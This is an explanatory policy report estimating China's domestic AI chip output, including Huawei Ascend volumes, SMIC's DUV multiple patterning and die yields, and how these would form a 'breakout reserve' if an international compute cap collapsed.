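# China's domestic AI chip production as a breakout reserve under a compute cap

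## What a compute cap limits and what a breakout reserve is

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power ("compute") a state may hold or use to train artificial intelligence. Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, spread over thousands of specialized chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the usual reasons why chips are convenient to regulate: large numbers of them are detectable, advanced training needs many of them, anyone can count them, and few companies make them.

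No compute cap is in force anywhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that the political will for their own draft does not yet exist. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In November the two presidents agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but that agreement does not limit computing power.

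China's chip industry matters here because most proposals assume a narrow supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a review of eight treaty proposals, judge that monitoring new chips is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the memory, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. China is building a second chain. Huawei designs the chips; SMIC, the country's leading contract manufacturer, and plants linked to Huawei fabricate them; and CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is starting to supply the memory. Barnett and Scher warn that such domestic production could eventually remove the control that a concentrated supply chain now offers. If a cap were agreed and then collapsed, how fast China could move past the old limit would depend largely on this second chain.

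### What a cap could limit

The most common proposal limits the size of a single training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) used the phrase for a ban on AI systems above a threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues chose the same number for the runs they would prohibit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes some precedent in ordinary regulation, since the EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order both used compute thresholds. It also calls a limit on large runs imprecise, because much of the danger may come from further training of an existing model or from running it. This kind of limit is a use cap, which restricts what people do with chips but not how many chips factories can make.

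A cap could instead limit the stock of chips or the processing speed (FLOP per second) that a state may hold. A production cap would limit how many AI chips anyone makes. Production caps are rarer, and Koopmanschap and Barten found them in only two of the eight proposals: the draft by Scher and colleagues and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025).

These limits are connected because the size of a run is processing speed multiplied by time. Nvidia's H100, the American chip used as the field's standard of comparison, performs at most 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At half that speed, one H100 needs about 64 years to complete 10^24 FLOP, 16 need four years, and 10,000 need a little over two days. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot data centers starting at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and think detection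 might fail below that. A hidden facility near that size could therefore break a 10^24 FLOP limit in under three days, so enforcing a cap on use depends on an accurate count of chips.

### How an AI chip is built

"Chip" can mean two different objects, and the difference matters for every production figure.

A fabrication plant prints many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Machines then cut the wafer into pieces called dies. The logic die does the arithmetic. Printing equipment limits it to about 850 square millimeters, but defects fall across the wafer at random and a bigger die is more likely to catch one, which is a good reason to stay well below that limit. The share of dies that work is called the yield.

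A logic die depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its data. Memory makers produce HBM by stacking memory dies, a difficult process with its own yield. The logic dies and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon, whose dense wiring carries data between them. The finished assembly is called the package. Nvidia's Blackwell package, for example, joins two large logic dies to eight memory stacks. According to the research group Epoch AI, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400, probably because smaller dies yield better.

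Counting dies as chips therefore doubles the total. Nvidia's chief executive said six million Blackwell processors had shipped by October 2025, but he was counting dies, so Epoch AI halved the number.

Making chips is also slow. In its model of Huawei's output, Epoch AI assumes a cycle time of five months from the start of a wafer to a finished chip. The cycle time sets a minimum for most of the timelines below.

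### What an H100-equivalent measures

Chips differ so much in computing power that analysts convert them into H100-equivalents instead of just counting them. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. If a chip does not support that format, as with the 910C, it divides the chip's 16-bit speed by the H100's 989 trillion. The two methods are consistent under total processing performance, a broader measure Epoch AI uses to compare number formats. This measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operand, and the H100 scores the same in both formats. The Ascend 950 reaches about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts as about half an H100.

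The unit compares chips by their rated peak arithmetic speed, and the most important thing it leaves out is memory. Huawei sells two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same logic dies, so they have the same H100-equivalent rating. One moves 1.6 terabytes per second to and from memory and the other moves 4, which makes the second much better for work that keeps rereading a large model from memory. The choice of measure can also change comparisons of total output. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's output in 2028 will be about 100 times what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM when measured in arithmetic, but 32 times when measured in memory bandwidth.

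A count of H100-equivalents also leaves out networking and software. A big training run spreads across tens of thousands of chips, and each one sits idle while it waits for data from the others. On software, Epoch AI cites a test in which an Nvidia rack produced nearly five times as much text per second after the program that ran the model was changed. It also reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek could not complete a training run for one of its models on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. For now, an H100-equivalent made by Huawei is probably less useful than one made by Nvidia.

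### Breakout and breakout time

Both terms come from nuclear arms control. Iran Watch's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* uses "breakout" in a legal and a technical sense. In the legal sense, a state breaks out of its commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the technical sense, it reaches nuclear weapons capability before diplomacy or force can stop it. In AI, breakout is a party's open or secret move to exceed a compute cap before others can respond.

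The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a fact sheet by a former inspector, defines breakout time as the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, about 27 kilograms. If a country's centrifuges could produce twelve times that amount in a year, its breakout time would be one month. According to an explainer in The Conversation, the limits in the 2015 Iran deal aimed to keep breakout time at about a year, to give other states enough time to respond.

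For AI, breakout time runs from the decision to break out until the party has a stated amount of computing power, or a finished training run. A rough version of the sum is:

breakout time = delay before the first extra chip + (target − chips already in hand) ÷ monthly output

As an illustration, suppose a state wants 100,000 H100-equivalents and has 20,000 hidden. If its first new wafers take five months and it can then make 20,000 H100-equivalents a month, it would reach its target in nine months. With 60,000 hidden, it would take seven. Completing a 10^26 FLOP run on all 100,000 at half of peak speed would add about three weeks.

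The nuclear comparison is loose, however, because a bomb needs a roughly fixed amount of uranium, while nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI system needs. That amount also falls as algorithms improve, which is why Miotti's draft treaty provides for lowering its thresholds over time. Any estimate of AI breakout time therefore has to specify the amount of compute to be reached.

The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* stresses that the uranium figure measures the material for one bomb and excludes building the bomb. A second explainer from the Washington Institute adds that the arithmetic assumes perfect performance. Chip estimates have the same weakness, because packaged chips still need servers, electricity, networking and people who can make a training run work.

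Barnett and Scher define breakout time broadly, as the time an actor would need for a given prohibited AI activity. In their 2025 research agenda, they list the breakout time for secret chip production among the open questions. They ask how long China or North Korea would need to produce an H100-class chip, starting from various realistic states of their supply chains. They also ask how much performance a state would lose by using older plants (a factor of 1.3, or of 5?) and how far it could scale up production if this became a very high priority. They do not estimate the answers in the agenda.

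### The breakout reserve

A breakout reserve is everything a party could turn into computing power above the cap, including half-finished goods from chipmaking. These goods are comparable to low-enriched uranium, which gives a country a head start on a nuclear weapon. Early enrichment takes most of the time and resources, as CFR Education's *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* explains, and the remaining enrichment to weapons grade is quicker. The reserve has four layers, which differ mainly in how long they take to become useful.

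| Layer | What it contains | What remains to be done | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared chips | Finished packages missing from the official count | Install them in a data center | Shortest, if servers and power are ready |
| Parts and unfinished wafers | Logic dies, memory stacks, wafers partway through a plant | Finish, package and test them | From packaging time alone up to nearly a full cycle |
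| Running plants | Lines already processing wafers, for AI or other uses | Start extra wafers with AI designs | About five months to the first extra chip, then a steady flow |
| Idle plants and tools | Closed plants, empty buildings, machines in storage | Install, calibrate and staff them, then run a full cycle | Longest |

The reserve does not include declared chips in monitored data centers. A government could immediately use those chips for a forbidden run, which would be a breakout under a use cap. But this would not add to the stock of chips, and the other side already knows how many there are.

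The number of undeclared chips is hard to estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a specific company. Of the remainder, it could attribute 1.12 million to China but not to a specific company. The gap is large enough to include a sizable hidden stock, though it is not evidence that anyone is hiding chips.

Undeclared chips and stored parts run out, but plants keep producing, so plants matter more the longer a breakout lasts. The form of the cap also affects how much of the reserve is in each layer. A cap on use lets plants run and parts accumulate legally, while a cap on production idles some running plants.

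Three borderline cases help to show where the definition bites.

A line that makes phone processors on a process that would also suit AI dies counts among the running plants, but it would make far fewer good AI dies than phone dies. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimeter Kirin 9020 phone dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would work at the same defect density. The same rule gives about 35% for a 400-square-millimeter die like those in the Ascend 950. Since each of those also takes up three times the area of a phone die, wafers that would have produced 100 good phone dies would produce about 17 good AI dies, enough for eight Ascend packages. Phone wafers already in the line can't be used because they carry the wrong circuit, so the five months begin only when new wafers enter production.

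A closed plant with its tools still in place also counts toward the reserve as an idle plant. A treaty could easily create such plants, because the regime Koopmanschap and Barten describe would halt production at any plant that inspectors cannot track. Halting a plant lengthens the breakout time by however long a restart takes, but the plant remains part of the reserve unless its tools are removed or destroyed.

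The warehouse of memory stacks is harder to value because memory computes nothing on its own, so its value depends on what other parts are available. A million of the older 16-gigabyte stacks that Chinese firms stockpiled before US export controls would fill 125,000 Ascend 910Cs, at eight stacks each. If 80% of packages survive assembly, as Epoch AI assumes, that gives 100,000 working chips, or roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents. But filling all 125,000 packages also takes 250,000 good logic dies. With only 50,000 dies, the same warehouse yields 20,000 working chips, and the rest of the memory sits unused until a plant makes more dies. Huawei cannot use the old stacks in the high-bandwidth version of the Ascend 950, which needs faster stacks of at least 24 gigabytes each, so this memory is useful only while someone can supply dies for the 910C.

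## How many AI chips China makes today

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 800,000 in 2025 and will produce about 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Huawei doesn't break down its shipments, so analysts estimate production from memory supplies, leaked plans and customer orders. Their totals for a single year can differ fourfold, partly because they don't all count the same thing.

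### The Ascend line

Huawei sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. The 910C, the main Ascend chip in 2025, joins two large logic dies to 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and counts as about 0.8 of an H100. Its design is Chinese, but a teardown cited by Epoch AI found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix.

Huawei's high-volume AI chip in 2026 is the 950PR. It has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth, probably because Huawei replaced HBM with a cheaper and more plentiful kind of memory. This makes the chip better suited to processing a user's prompt than to generating the answer. Huawei aims the 950DT, the version with HBM, mainly at training.

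The 950 is equivalent to about half an H100, which makes it weaker than the 910C by that measure. But *Huawei's new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), a Reuters report from March 2026, describes the 950PR as a small improvement in raw computing power. Both can be true because the 910C lacks 8-bit support and runs 8-bit models at its 16-bit speed of roughly 800 trillion operations per second, while the 950 runs them at 1,000 trillion, about a quarter faster. The H100-equivalent measure rates the 910C higher because it counts a 16-bit operation as more computation than an 8-bit one.

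Huawei's next chip, the 960, was due in the fourth quarter of 2027 under the company's September 2025 roadmap, with the 970 a year later, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). In September 2026 Huawei split the 960 into two versions, as it had done with the 950. The 960DT, the training version, is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Cooter (2026), in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, points out that the 960DT is three quarters ahead of the old plan and the 960PR one quarter ahead. Huawei also named a chip for 2029, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

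On paper, each new generation doubles the performance of the last, which would make a 960 worth about one H100. But SMIC will make the 960 on the same process as the 950, so Epoch AI expects the gain to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. If twice the computing power takes about twice the silicon, a plant that switches from the 950 to the 960 will make about half as many chips but roughly the same number of H100-equivalents. The number of chips made in 2027 could therefore fall or stay flat without any loss of computing power.

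### What the 1.5 million consists of

Epoch AI based its 2026 estimate on the memory available for each product. The unit counts below are its median estimates. The third column applies the ratings above to those counts, and its sum matches the published total.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | Not HBM; could come from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly from a stockpile |
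| 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
| 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | Smuggled HBM |
| Total | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | |

About a third of these chips, 510,000 in all, use foreign HBM. They account for about 43% of the computing power because the 910C has the highest rating. Some of the 910Cs may also contain TSMC logic dies from Huawei's stockpile. Epoch AI expects the stockpiled HBM to run out during 2026.

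For a breakout, the monthly rate matters more than the yearly total. Production of 880,000 H100-equivalents a year averages about 73,000 a month. Without foreign HBM the rate drops to about 42,000 a month, three quarters of it from 950PRs. The 950DTs with Chinese HBM, which are the chips best suited to training, contribute only about 10,000 a month. Once the first extra chips had come off the line, China would need about six weeks to add 100,000 H100-equivalents at the full rate, ten weeks without foreign HBM, or ten months with those 950DTs alone.

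Some of these inputs are less certain than others. The figure of 750,000 950PRs, half of all the units, comes from a Huawei plan that two sources described to Reuters before mass production began. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figure highly speculative because it infers the quantity from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. Epoch AI also assumes that the 950DTs of 2026 are a 96-gigabyte version. If Huawei builds the full 144-gigabyte version instead, the same memory would be enough for about 213,000 chips rather than 320,000.

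*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the most detailed breakdown of 2025 shipments by model. It estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly the older 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. The 910B has one logic die and the 910C has two, so a 910B should count as half a 910C, or roughly 0.4 of an H100. If the other 152,000 chips shipped in 2025 were all 910Bs, that year's total comes to about 580,000 H100-equivalents. From 2025 to 2026, then, the number of chips nearly doubles while total computing power grows by only about half.

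### Why the estimates disagree

Several other figures come from officials and unnamed insiders. US officials gave Congress an estimate in June 2025. That September, Bloomberg's sources described Huawei's plans in a report that Gulf News published as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Epoch AI also cites a Wall Street Journal report on Huawei's expected shipments.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | What it counts |
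|---|---|---|---|
| US officials | At most 200,000 | – | Chips |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | Chips; for 2026, only those that Chinese HBM could supply |
| Bloomberg's sources | Up to 1 million | Up to 1.6 million | Dies, including stock |
| Reuters' sources | – | 750,000 | Planned shipments of the 950PR alone |
| Wall Street Journal | – | 1.5 million | Expected shipments of all Ascends |
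| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Chips produced |

Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million counts dies, so it doesn't confirm the 1.5 million from Epoch AI and the Wall Street Journal. Bloomberg's sources expected 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip with four, which comes to 1.6 million dies but only 700,000 chips.

Counting dies instead of chips also narrows the disagreement about 2025. Bloomberg's sources expected about 300,000 910Cs that year, less than half of the 653,000 that Patel and colleagues reported. In dies, the SemiAnalysis figures come to about 1.46 million, against Bloomberg's "up to 1 million". Bloomberg's 300,000 910Cs would use about 600,000 dies. If the remaining dies, up to 400,000, went into single-die 910Bs, Huawei would have made up to 700,000 chips in total, close to the other two estimates.

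Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips contain about 3 million logic dies, nearly twice Bloomberg's die count for the same year, but most of them are the 950's smaller dies. If all of Bloomberg's dies were as large as those in the 910C, Epoch AI's total would need only about a third more silicon. Both estimates are therefore compatible with fairly similar output from the plants.

It is not clear what the four-die chip was. Gulf News links it to the 950DT, but Epoch AI says that chip has two compute dies. A purported image of the 950PR appears to show separate input/output dies next to its two compute dies, and Bloomberg's sources may have counted all of them. Alternatively, Huawei may have changed the design.

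Bloomberg's figures also include dies that Huawei already had in inventory, so they suit a sales forecast but overstate what the plants can produce. The projections rely on Huawei's internal yield estimates, and the same sources described actual yields as underwhelming. Packaging causes further losses. If 80% of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes, 700,000 finished chips would require about 2 million good dies, not 1.6 million. Bloomberg's numbers are consistent only if they exclude dies lost in packaging or if Huawei expected to lose very few.

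The SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026 is low for a different reason. Patel and colleagues argued that Huawei would run out of foreign HBM and that Chinese plants could supply enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models, and published ten days before Huawei announced the 950 series. Epoch AI's count of chips with Chinese HBM, 240,000, is close to theirs, although a 950DT needs half as many memory stacks as a 910C. The rest of the gap comes from the 950PR, which needs no HBM, and from foreign memory that SemiAnalysis expected to be gone.

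The official figure of 200,000 is the hardest to reconcile with the others, and Patel and colleagues thought it was far off. If it covered only dies from Chinese plants, it would miss the chips Huawei built from TSMC dies. But that wouldn't explain the whole gap if SemiAnalysis was right to expect SMIC alone to make enough dies for a million 910Cs in 2025.

Every annual figure is uncertain because a chip takes months to make. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Epoch AI assumes five. Reuters' sources expected mass production of the 950PR to begin in April 2026. A wafer started that month would become a finished chip in September by Epoch AI's figure and in December by JP Morgan's. If JP Morgan is right, Huawei would have to start most of the wafers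 well before April to finish 750,000 950PRs in 2026. Epoch AI dates volume production to the first quarter, which would make that total slightly easier to reach.

### What Huawei has said about supply

Remarks by Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, in September 2026 give some reason to doubt that 1.5 million chips will reach customers by the end of the year. Xu said that Huawei cannot satisfy demand even within China, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026). He described the market supply of 950PRs as "not very big" and expected large-scale supply of 950DT systems to start only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. He also hoped that Huawei's suppliers would expand faster. Liang (2026) reported in August, in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, that none of the older 910C chips were left to buy.

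Xu and Epoch AI could both be right, since a chip can leave the packaging line months before a customer has a working system. But the 2026 total depends heavily on the last few months of the year. If all 320,000 950DTs were delayed until 2027, the 2026 total would fall to 1.18 million chips, or about 720,000 H100-equivalents. If half of the 950PRs were delayed too, the total would be about 800,000 chips and 530,000 H100-equivalents, no better than 2025.

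Other remarks point to large-scale production. AsiaOne reported that Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that link many Ascends into one machine, to more than 370 customers. *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (母, 2026), a Chinese summary of Xu's session with the press, connects the figure to the 910C system with 384 chips. A thousand full systems would hold 384,000 910Cs. This total covers 2025 and most of 2026 and leaves out chips that Huawei sold in smaller servers, so it fits well within the estimates of Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis. Huawei also said that it was deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 cards built on the 950. When complete, that cluster would use about a sixth of the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

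Revenue provides another rough check. Huawei expects about $12 billion from its AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Over 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each. BNN Bloomberg reported prices of 50,000 yuan (about $6,900) for the 950PR and 70,000 yuan (about $9,700) for the version with HBM, so the average looks right. But sales may include servers and networking equipment, in which case the revenue would imply fewer chips. The Information also reported that the price of the 950PR rose 20% after Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT. At that price the two 950 models would bring in $11.6 billion, leaving almost nothing for 430,000 910Cs.

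### Cambricon and the other designers

Cambricon is Huawei's largest domestic rival in AI chip design. Deng (2026) expects the two companies to dominate China's market for AI servers (*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). Cambricon has grown partly because buyers who could not get Huawei's Ascend chips turned to it, according to Bloomberg's sources in Gulf News. Patel and colleagues note that its chips are especially popular with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also increasing production of their own AI chips.

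Production figures for these companies are much sparser than for Huawei, but market shares give a rough range. Epoch AI assumes in its smuggling estimate that Huawei accounts for 80% of China's domestic AI computing output. On that basis, all other Chinese producers would make about 220,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, out of a national total of 1.1 million. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) gives Huawei a lower share, roughly 60% of the Chinese AI chip market by the end of 2026. Applied to domestic production, that share would raise the others' output to nearly 600,000 H100-equivalents. This is probably too high, because the Chinese market also includes imported chips and market share measures sales rather than computing power.

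Some of the other chipmakers are still small. Biren's revenue rose almost twentyfold in a year, to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, according to Hart. That is about 3% of what Huawei expects from Ascend in an average half-year. At Huawei's average of $8,000 per chip, that revenue would equal about 23,000 chips.

The smaller designers matter to a breakout mainly because they use the same suppliers as Huawei. Cambricon competes with Huawei for manufacturing capacity at SMIC, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as the other designers grow. In a breakout, the government could instead give all of the memory to whichever chip used it best, so the national total is a better starting point for estimating breakout production than Huawei's output alone.

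## Making logic dies without the best lithography machines

SMIC makes most of the new logic dies for Huawei, Cambricon and China's smaller AI chip designers. Its most advanced process packs transistors about as tightly as TSMC's 6nm-class process, but it uses an older type of lithography machine, so each wafer goes through many more steps. The extra steps slow production and spoil more dies, which limits how many AI chips a Chinese plant could make in a breakout.

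### How SMIC prints lines finer than one exposure allows

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Etching then cuts the pattern into the layer below. The wavelength of the light largely determines how close together the lines can be. SMIC's deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometers, while the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that China cannot buy use 13.5 nanometers.

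Pitch is the distance from one line to the same point on the next. A single DUV exposure can print lines at a pitch down to roughly 80 nanometers. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut up a Huawei phone chip and measured a pitch of 32.5 nanometers in the finest wiring of SMIC's newest process (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*).

There are two ways around the limit. A chipmaker can split a dense pattern among several masks and expose the layer once for each, putting every new set of lines into the gaps left by the last. Any misalignment makes some gaps too narrow and others too wide. The alternative is self-aligned patterning, which multiplies the lines with thin films and needs fewer critical exposures. Ahmad and Wagner worked out how SMIC probably uses it to make fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors:

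1. The machine prints coarse parallel lines at a pitch of 128 nanometers, which one exposure can easily manage.
2. Other tools coat the lines with a thin film, then etch the film away everywhere except on the two sides of each line.
3. Another etch removes the original lines. Two thin walls remain for each one, at a pitch of 64 nanometers.
4. SMIC repeats the coating and etching, using the walls as the new lines. That leaves four walls for each original line, at a pitch of 32 nanometers.
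5. Further exposures mark where to cut the walls into separate pieces, and a final etch transfers the pattern into the silicon.

Stopping after the third step gives double patterning, and the full sequence is quadruple patterning. Notebookcheck says quadruple patterning lets SMIC approach the density of EUV processes. SMIC appears to use quadruple patterning for the fins and the lowest layer of wiring, and double patterning for the next two layers. TSMC's comparable N6 process needs only double patterning for its lowest layer of wiring, which has a pitch of about 40 nanometers.

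Each added film, etch and mask takes time and can introduce a defect. The cutting masks must also line up with the existing pattern to within a few nanometers. Self-alignment reduces this problem but does not remove it, because uneven films produce uneven lines. In SMIC's finest wiring, the line widths alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nanometers.

The added work raises prices for customers. In early 2024 SMIC was charging 40% to 50% more than TSMC for similar processes, according to Financial Times sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*. A government in a breakout would probably accept the higher price, but it would still face the delays and defects.

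### From N+2 to a 5nm-class process

SMIC calls its successive 7nm-class processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. Huawei returned to making its own phone processors in late 2023 with a chip on N+2, and moved to N+3 two years later with the Kirin 9030. Names like "7nm" no longer refer to the size of any particular part, so transistor density is a better way to compare processes. Ahmad and Wagner calculate about 113 million transistors per square millimeter for N+3, slightly more than the 108 million they give for TSMC's N6. Nvidia's newest chips use a TSMC process with about 224 million, according to Epoch AI.

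Part of SMIC's gain over N+2 came from shrinking the standard cell, the repeating block used to build logic, by about 18% in area. SMIC also puts one of the transistor's electrical contacts directly on top of its active region instead of off to the side, which TSMC does not do on N6. The process matches N6 in density, but Huawei's chips are still inefficient. The fastest core in the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap partly to Huawei's core designs and partly to the manufacturing process.

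TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, concluded in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* that N+3 is much less dense than commercial 5nm processes, although some observers had expected it to be a 5nm process. One of the firm's analysts also expected the tight wiring to cause serious yield problems, according to 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. Reports from China had already wrongly credited a Huawei laptop with a 5nm chip in 2025. LaPedus recounts in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* that TechInsights found SMIC had made the chip on N+2.

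SMIC's next step, N+4, would probably be a true 5nm-class process. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that it could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimeter, equal to TSMC's first 5nm process. SMIC would need quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring layer to reach that density. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible on its own but expect the combination to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+4 for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. In mid-2025 an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen believed that SMIC had a "5.5nm" process on a pilot line, with yields below 20%. There is no good evidence of volume production since then. Bloomberg's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) puts Huawei and SMIC about five years behind TSMC.

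A 5nm-class process might not help in a breakout. The consultant Sam Wang, quoted by LaPedus, estimates that a large AI die would yield about 25% on a 7nm-class process in China and 15% on a 5nm-class one. Epoch AI expects N+4 to raise density by 20%. If computing power rises in proportion to density, each good die would do 20% more work but each wafer would have 40% fewer good dies, so the wafer would deliver about 28% less computing power. A government that wanted as much compute as possible within a year would do better to stay with the older process until yields on the new one improved.

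### From defects to finished packages

The simplest estimate of yield treats defects as random specks scattered evenly over the wafer:

Y = exp(−D × A)

Y is the yield, D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimeter, and A is the area of the die in square centimeters. Doubling the area squares the yield, so if half of small dies work, a quarter of dies twice as large will.

Epoch AI's 70% yield figure for the 137-square-millimeter Kirin 9020 phone die implies a defect density, D, of −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37, or about 0.26 defects per square centimeter. The table applies that density to larger dies on a standard 300-millimeter wafer and allows for the incomplete dies around its edge.

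| Die area | Example | Yield | Dies per wafer | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | Kirin 9020 | 70% (assumed) | 460 | 320 |
| 400 mm² | Ascend 950 | 35% | 143 | 50 |
| 665 mm² | Ascend 910C | 18% | 80 | 14 |
| 800 mm² | Near the size limit | 12% | 65 | 8 |

An Ascend 950 needs two logic dies, so a wafer supplies enough for 25 packages. If 80% of packages survive assembly, that leaves 20 working chips, equivalent to about 10 H100s. A wafer of 910C dies would supply seven packages, of which fewer than six would work, equivalent to about 4.5 H100s. Although the 950 is the weaker chip, switching to it more than doubles the computing power from each wafer. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* also identifies smaller dies combined with advanced packaging as China's route to reasonable yields and large volumes.

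The 70% is an assumption, and SMIC doesn't publish its yields. Reported figures vary widely:

- In June 2024, four out of five Ascend 910B dies were defective, according to Asia Financial's *Four of five Huawei AI chips defective as US sanctions bite*, which also mentions frequent equipment failures.
- In early 2025, the Financial Times reported that the yield on Ascend chips had doubled within a year, from 20% to 40%, according to TechPowerUp.
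- In mid-2025, TD Cowen's analyst put SMIC's 7nm yield at 60% to 70%, up from less than 40% in late 2023. The analyst was discussing Huawei's phone shipments, so this probably refers to phone dies.
- Wang's estimates for the 7nm class run from 46% for a phone processor down to the 25% for a large AI die.

The TD Cowen figure supports Epoch AI's starting point, but the formula seems to underestimate yield for big dies. It gives 18% for the 665-square-millimeter die in the 910B and 910C, close to the yield reported in 2024 but less than half the 40% reported in 2025. A 40% yield implies a defect density of only 0.14. At that density, 58% of the Ascend 950's dies would work, enough for about 41 packages per wafer instead of 25.

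Judging by Wang's numbers, the formula also seems to underestimate yields for large dies. If a phone die of 137 square millimeters yields 46%, the formula predicts only 2% for a die of 665 square millimeters. One reason for the mismatch is that defects tend to cluster, so some dies have several and others have none. Manufacturers can also sell a partly defective die by switching off the damaged section. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that the 910B has fewer active AI cores than the original 910 and thinks the likely reason is poor yields or limited capacity at SMIC.

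Yields on the 950 may be lower, however, because Epoch AI expects it to use N+3, which is newer and has more demanding wiring than the N+2 process used for the Kirin 9020 and the SMIC-made 910 dies. If N+3 performs as badly as Wang's 5nm-class process, the yield of a 400-square-millimeter die would be between 15% and 36%, giving 10 to 26 packages per wafer. The estimate of 25 packages is therefore reasonable for 2026, but the true number could be less than half that or more than 50% higher.

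### Why an Ascend takes eight months

JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes eight months to make, with about six months for processing the wafer and two for packaging and assembly, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. TSMC processes a 7nm-class wafer in 90 to 100 days, roughly half the time SMIC takes. Advanced packaging at TSMC adds another 30 to 60 days, bringing its total to four or five months.

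Multiple patterning can't be the whole explanation because TSMC's first 7nm process also relied on DUV alone. 3DTested suggests that SMIC may have too few of the better DUV machines, or slower tools and less automation. In a breakout, a plant could finish AI wafers sooner by moving them to the front of the line if wafers spend much of the six months waiting for machines. This would save little time if most of the six months goes into processing.

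Epoch AI's shorter figure of five months comes from its model of memory supply, which measures time from the start of memory wafer production. Logic wafers may well take longer. In the earlier example of a state with 20,000 hidden H100-equivalents, using eight months instead of five lengthens the breakout time from nine months to twelve.

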